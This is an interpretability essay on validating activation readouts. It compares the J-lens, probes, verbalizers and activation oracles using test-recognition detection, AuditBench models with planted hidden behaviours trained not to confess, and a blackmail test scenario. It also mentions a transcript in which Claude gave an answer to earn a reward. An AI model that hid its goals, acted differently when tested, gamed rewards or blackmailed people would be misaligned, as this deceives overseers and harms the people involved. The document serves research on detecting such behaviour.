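The wording of a prompt may also give the answer away, and text-only baselines can check for this. Donnelly and colleagues, who trained a model to write the sign § when it recognizes a test, found an example in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a readout could score very well on this set by detecting one word. One probe direction scored 0.931 on it but 0.477 on real conversations, slightly worse than chance.

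For verbalizers, the corresponding controls are to withhold the activation or to supply one from a different text. If the description stays the same, the activation can't be the reason for it.

### What a successful swap supports

Interventions are the most direct test of whether a model uses what a readout shows. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses them to compare the three main lenses. On 50 two-step questions, swapping one intermediate for another with J-lens directions made the answer that matched the new intermediate the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Swaps with logit-lens or tuned-lens directions worked substantially less often on all three models. These results, and the ablation results in which removing J-lens directions had about twice the effect, are a good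 reason to favour the J-lens in general when the lenses disagree about an intermediate step, but they don't show which lens is right on a particular prompt.

Random damage to an activation would rarely produce the exact answer expected from a swap. In a stronger test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which requires getting from 21 to 42 to 49. When Anthropic's researchers replaced 42 with 63, the top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The model applied the remaining steps each time. If the swap had simply pushed it towards saying a certain number, inserting 63 should have had the same effect in both cases.

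### How an intervention can mislead

A swap can also produce the right answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network. In a version of that example, an activation has three numbers, and the output is twice the second number plus the third. A positive output means "eight" and a negative one means "six".

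| | Activation | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text about a spider | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Text about an ant | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Spider text after the swap | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The first number tracks the animal but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero without intervention. Only the third both tracks the animal and determines the answer. The researcher swaps along the direction (1, 1, 0), replacing the spider text's component along that direction with the ant text's. The output then exactly matches the output for an ant, although the third number still represents a spider. This happens because the difference between the animals in the first number also changes the second, which the model doesn't use without the swap.

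Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in real models, including in factual recall. To check for it, they split the direction into a part that can affect the output and a part that can't, then swap only the part that can. In the example, that part is (0, 1, 0). Both texts have zero there, so the swap does nothing, which shows that the original effect was an illusion. Swapping along (0, 0, 1), the direction the model actually uses, still changes the output.

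Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition would count some good explanations as illusions, and that the cases found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about what should count as an illusion. Either way, the example shows that a matching answer isn't enough to establish how the model reached it.

Directions found by searching for the most effective swap are the most exposed to this problem. J-lens directions are somewhat safer, because a number with no average effect on the final vector has a column of zeros in J and so has no weight in any J-lens direction. In the example, the J-lens direction would be (0, 2, 1), which detects the animal only through the third number. But a swap along this direction would still write most of the change into the unused second number, so the J-lens is safer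 for reading than for intervening.

### What a failed intervention leaves open

In the systematic test of swaps like the one from France to China, 42 of 48 swaps between countries gave the matching answer at normal strength, compared with none of 48 between number words. Most failures occurred where the J-lens had shown the original concept only weakly before the swap. The number-word swaps may have failed because the model handles small numbers without the J-space, or because the J-lens directions for number words are poor. Swapping 42 for 63 worked in the same model, so a failure in one task is weak evidence about another.

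An experiment can also miss an effect by asking the wrong question. In another experiment, Claude read sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Anthropic's researchers removed the J-lens direction for the concept, here "France", from the layers between 38% and 54% of the model's depth. Claude could still name the country when asked. But when told to name a country the sentence didn't describe, it wrongly gave the implied one about five times as often as before. A researcher who had tested only naming would have concluded that Claude didn't use "France" in those layers.

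An intervention has also helped to decide between two descriptions of the same direction. One SAE feature was most active on scientific and technical prose, which suggests a label such as "technical writing", but applying the J-lens to its direction gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature was also active in the blackmail test, where suppressing it reduced the number of responses that called the scenario a test from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50. This favours "fake" over "technical writing". However, the direction promotes words such as "fake", so suppressing it may have made Claude less likely to use them without changing what it recognized. Measuring what Claude did next would avoid that problem.

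### Models with a planted property

Researchers can also create a model in which they already know the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model using ordinary chat and, in most conditions, one other tool. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

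With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to complete, and it raised success to 58.0%. Activation oracles beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and SAEs helped little on any type of model.

The logit lens may have shown the behaviours despite that result. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced relevant evidence that didn't help the agent, because it rarely used the tool, couldn't separate signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Tools that read or alter activations helped on some models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but made almost no difference on average for models trained on examples of it. How useful a readout looks can therefore depend on how researchers planted the property, and a naturally occurring property might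 resemble neither kind of planted property.

Donnelly and colleagues' § model provides a label for each prompt, so the readouts can be compared directly. The table gives the AUC for the best probe, the best of 22 ways of scoring the J-lens, and the best activation-oracle question, all using activations from just before the model starts to reason.

| Prompts | Probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
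| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No readout is best on every dataset. The J-lens clearly beats the oracle on real conversations, but the oracle has a small lead on EvalAwareBench, and no readout does clearly better than chance on the Triggers set. So if the J-lens and the oracle disagree about a particular prompt, their median scores are a poor guide to which is right.

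The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Donnelly and colleagues chose the best version of each method using the same labels they scored it on. When they switched off the oracle's special training and again chose the best of 18 versions, the base model reached 0.580, only slightly below the oracle's 0.632.

Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation reduced the sign to below 1% of answers on every set in that test, which suggests that the sign tracks the idea of an evaluation. But the sign's correlations with the original model's remarks also show its bias towards exam-like prompts. The correlation was 0.42 for remarks about exam-like questions and −0.09 for remarks about someone testing the model's behaviour.

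### When two readouts agree

Agreement between two methods is weaker confirmation when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 activations contain a concept, and each of two readouts lists it in 60% of the activations that contain it and 2% of those that don't. If their errors are independent, both will list it correctly in about 36 cases and wrongly in about 4. Now suppose that when one readout lists the concept, the other also lists it 80% of the time if the concept is there and 50% of the time if it isn't. Both will then list it correctly in about 48 cases and wrongly in about 99.

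| Evidence | Correct | False alarms | Chance that the concept is there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One readout lists it | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| Both list it, independent errors | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Both list it, correlated errors | 48 | 99 | 33% |

The second readout raises the probability from 23% to 90% if the two readouts' errors are independent, but only to 33% if they are correlated, even though each readout's individual accuracy is the same in both cases.

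The J-lens and natural language autoencoders probably share some errors. They read the same activations, and the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, including the unembedding matrix that the J-lens uses. An accidental similarity between two words in that matrix or artificial wording in a prompt could cause errors in both.

The clear relationship between them on evaluation awareness therefore can't show whether both are right or both make the same error. A further check can't show this either. Anthropic's researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, and the J-lens score fell on all 11 sets of prompts, clearly so on eight. We would expect that fall whether the score detects the model's suspicion that it is being tested or artificial wording in the prompts.

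The comparison that included the "Russian" claim has the same limitation, because its answer key came from the autoencoder study. On the transcript with the Russian reply, an agent using the J-lens scored 6.0 out of 10, while one using the autoencoder scored 9.9. On a transcript where Claude gave an even number to earn a reward, the J-lens agent scored 4.5 and the autoencoder agent scored 10.0. The two agents scored about the same on the other four transcripts, but this is only evidence that the methods agree, not that they are accurate.

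A second method is more useful if it would fail for different reasons than the first. In multi-step arithmetic, for example, interventions based on differences between average activations took effect at about the depths where the J-lens showed each number. These interventions involve neither the J-lens nor the vocabulary, so it is hard to think of an error that would produce both results.

To measure how strongly two readouts' errors are correlated, a researcher has to count how often both are wrong on cases with a known answer. The § model would suit this, although Donnelly and colleagues didn't test autoencoders on it.

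### A worked case

Suppose a model is reading the emails in the blackmail test. At one token in an email's sign-off, the J-lens lists "black" among its top ten tokens. A verbalizer writes that the model is considering blackmailing the executive. A probe for blackmail detects nothing in the same activation.

The claim at issue could be that the activation represents blackmail, that the model is itself considering blackmail, or that its reply depends on this. The verbalizer's sentence suggests that the model is considering blackmail, the J-lens supports at most the claim that the activation represents it, and what the probe shows depends on its training examples. It is best to check first whether the activation represents blackmail at all.

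The fragment "black" is the easiest part to resolve. The researcher can score the same activation with whole-word directions for "blackmail", "blacklist", "black hole" and any name in the emails that starts with "Black". If "blackmail" scores far above the others, the J-lens and the verbalizer agree about the concept. If a name scores highest, the J-lens result doesn't support the verbalizer's output.

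Next, the researcher changes one fact while keeping nearly all the wording, for example by making the executive's affair public knowledge so that the model has no secret to threaten anyone with. If "blackmail" disappears from both readouts, they were responding to the leverage. If it remains in both, they may be responding to the general topic of affairs and executives, and their agreement is weak evidence. The researcher can also have another model describe the emails without access to the activations. If that model mentions blackmail as often as the verbalizer does, the verbalizer may have guessed it from the text it could reconstruct.

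The probe's negative result matters only if the probe would normally detect blackmail at this layer and token. The researcher can measure this on emails that state the threat openly. Suppose the probe has a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the other evidence makes it equally likely that blackmail is represented or not. If the probe detects 95% of the open threats, a negative result lowers the probability that blackmail is represented from 50% to about 5%. If it detects only 30%, the probability falls only to about 42%. A probe trained on replies that contain threats could easily have a detection rate that low here, because the model hasn't started its reply yet.

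To test whether the reply depends on the representation, the researcher removes the "blackmail" direction and samples many replies. As controls, they remove the direction for "affair" and a random direction, keeping the size of the change the same. They count replies that contain a threat, whether or not the word "blackmail" appears, since removing the direction could suppress the word without removing the threat. They also ask the edited model what someone could do with the information in the emails.

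| Result of removing "blackmail" | What it implies |
| --- | --- |
| Threats become rarer, but not with either control | The reply depends on something specific to blackmail |
| Threats become equally rare when "affair" is removed | The reply may depend on the affair more generally |
| Threats are as common as before, and the model still names blackmail when asked | The edit probably missed the representation, so the test is uninformative |
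| Threats are as common as before, but the model no longer names blackmail | The threats probably don't depend on the representation that the model uses to name blackmail |

If the model never makes threats in this scenario, the first three measurements have nothing to detect. The researcher would then need to measure another outcome, such as whether the model warns someone about the secret or gives blackmail as a reason for refusing.

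Even a clear effect on threats does not show whom the activation represents as the blackmailer, because a model could rely on the same direction to recognize a risk of blackmail and to plan it. To check, the researcher can write a second set of emails with nearly the same words, in which the executive holds the secret and threatens the model's operator. If the verbalizer still writes that the model is considering blackmail, it has recognized the topic and supplied the roles itself. If it correctly names the executive as the blackmailer, its original description becomes more credible. The J-lens would not help check that description, because "black" could appear for both sets of emails.
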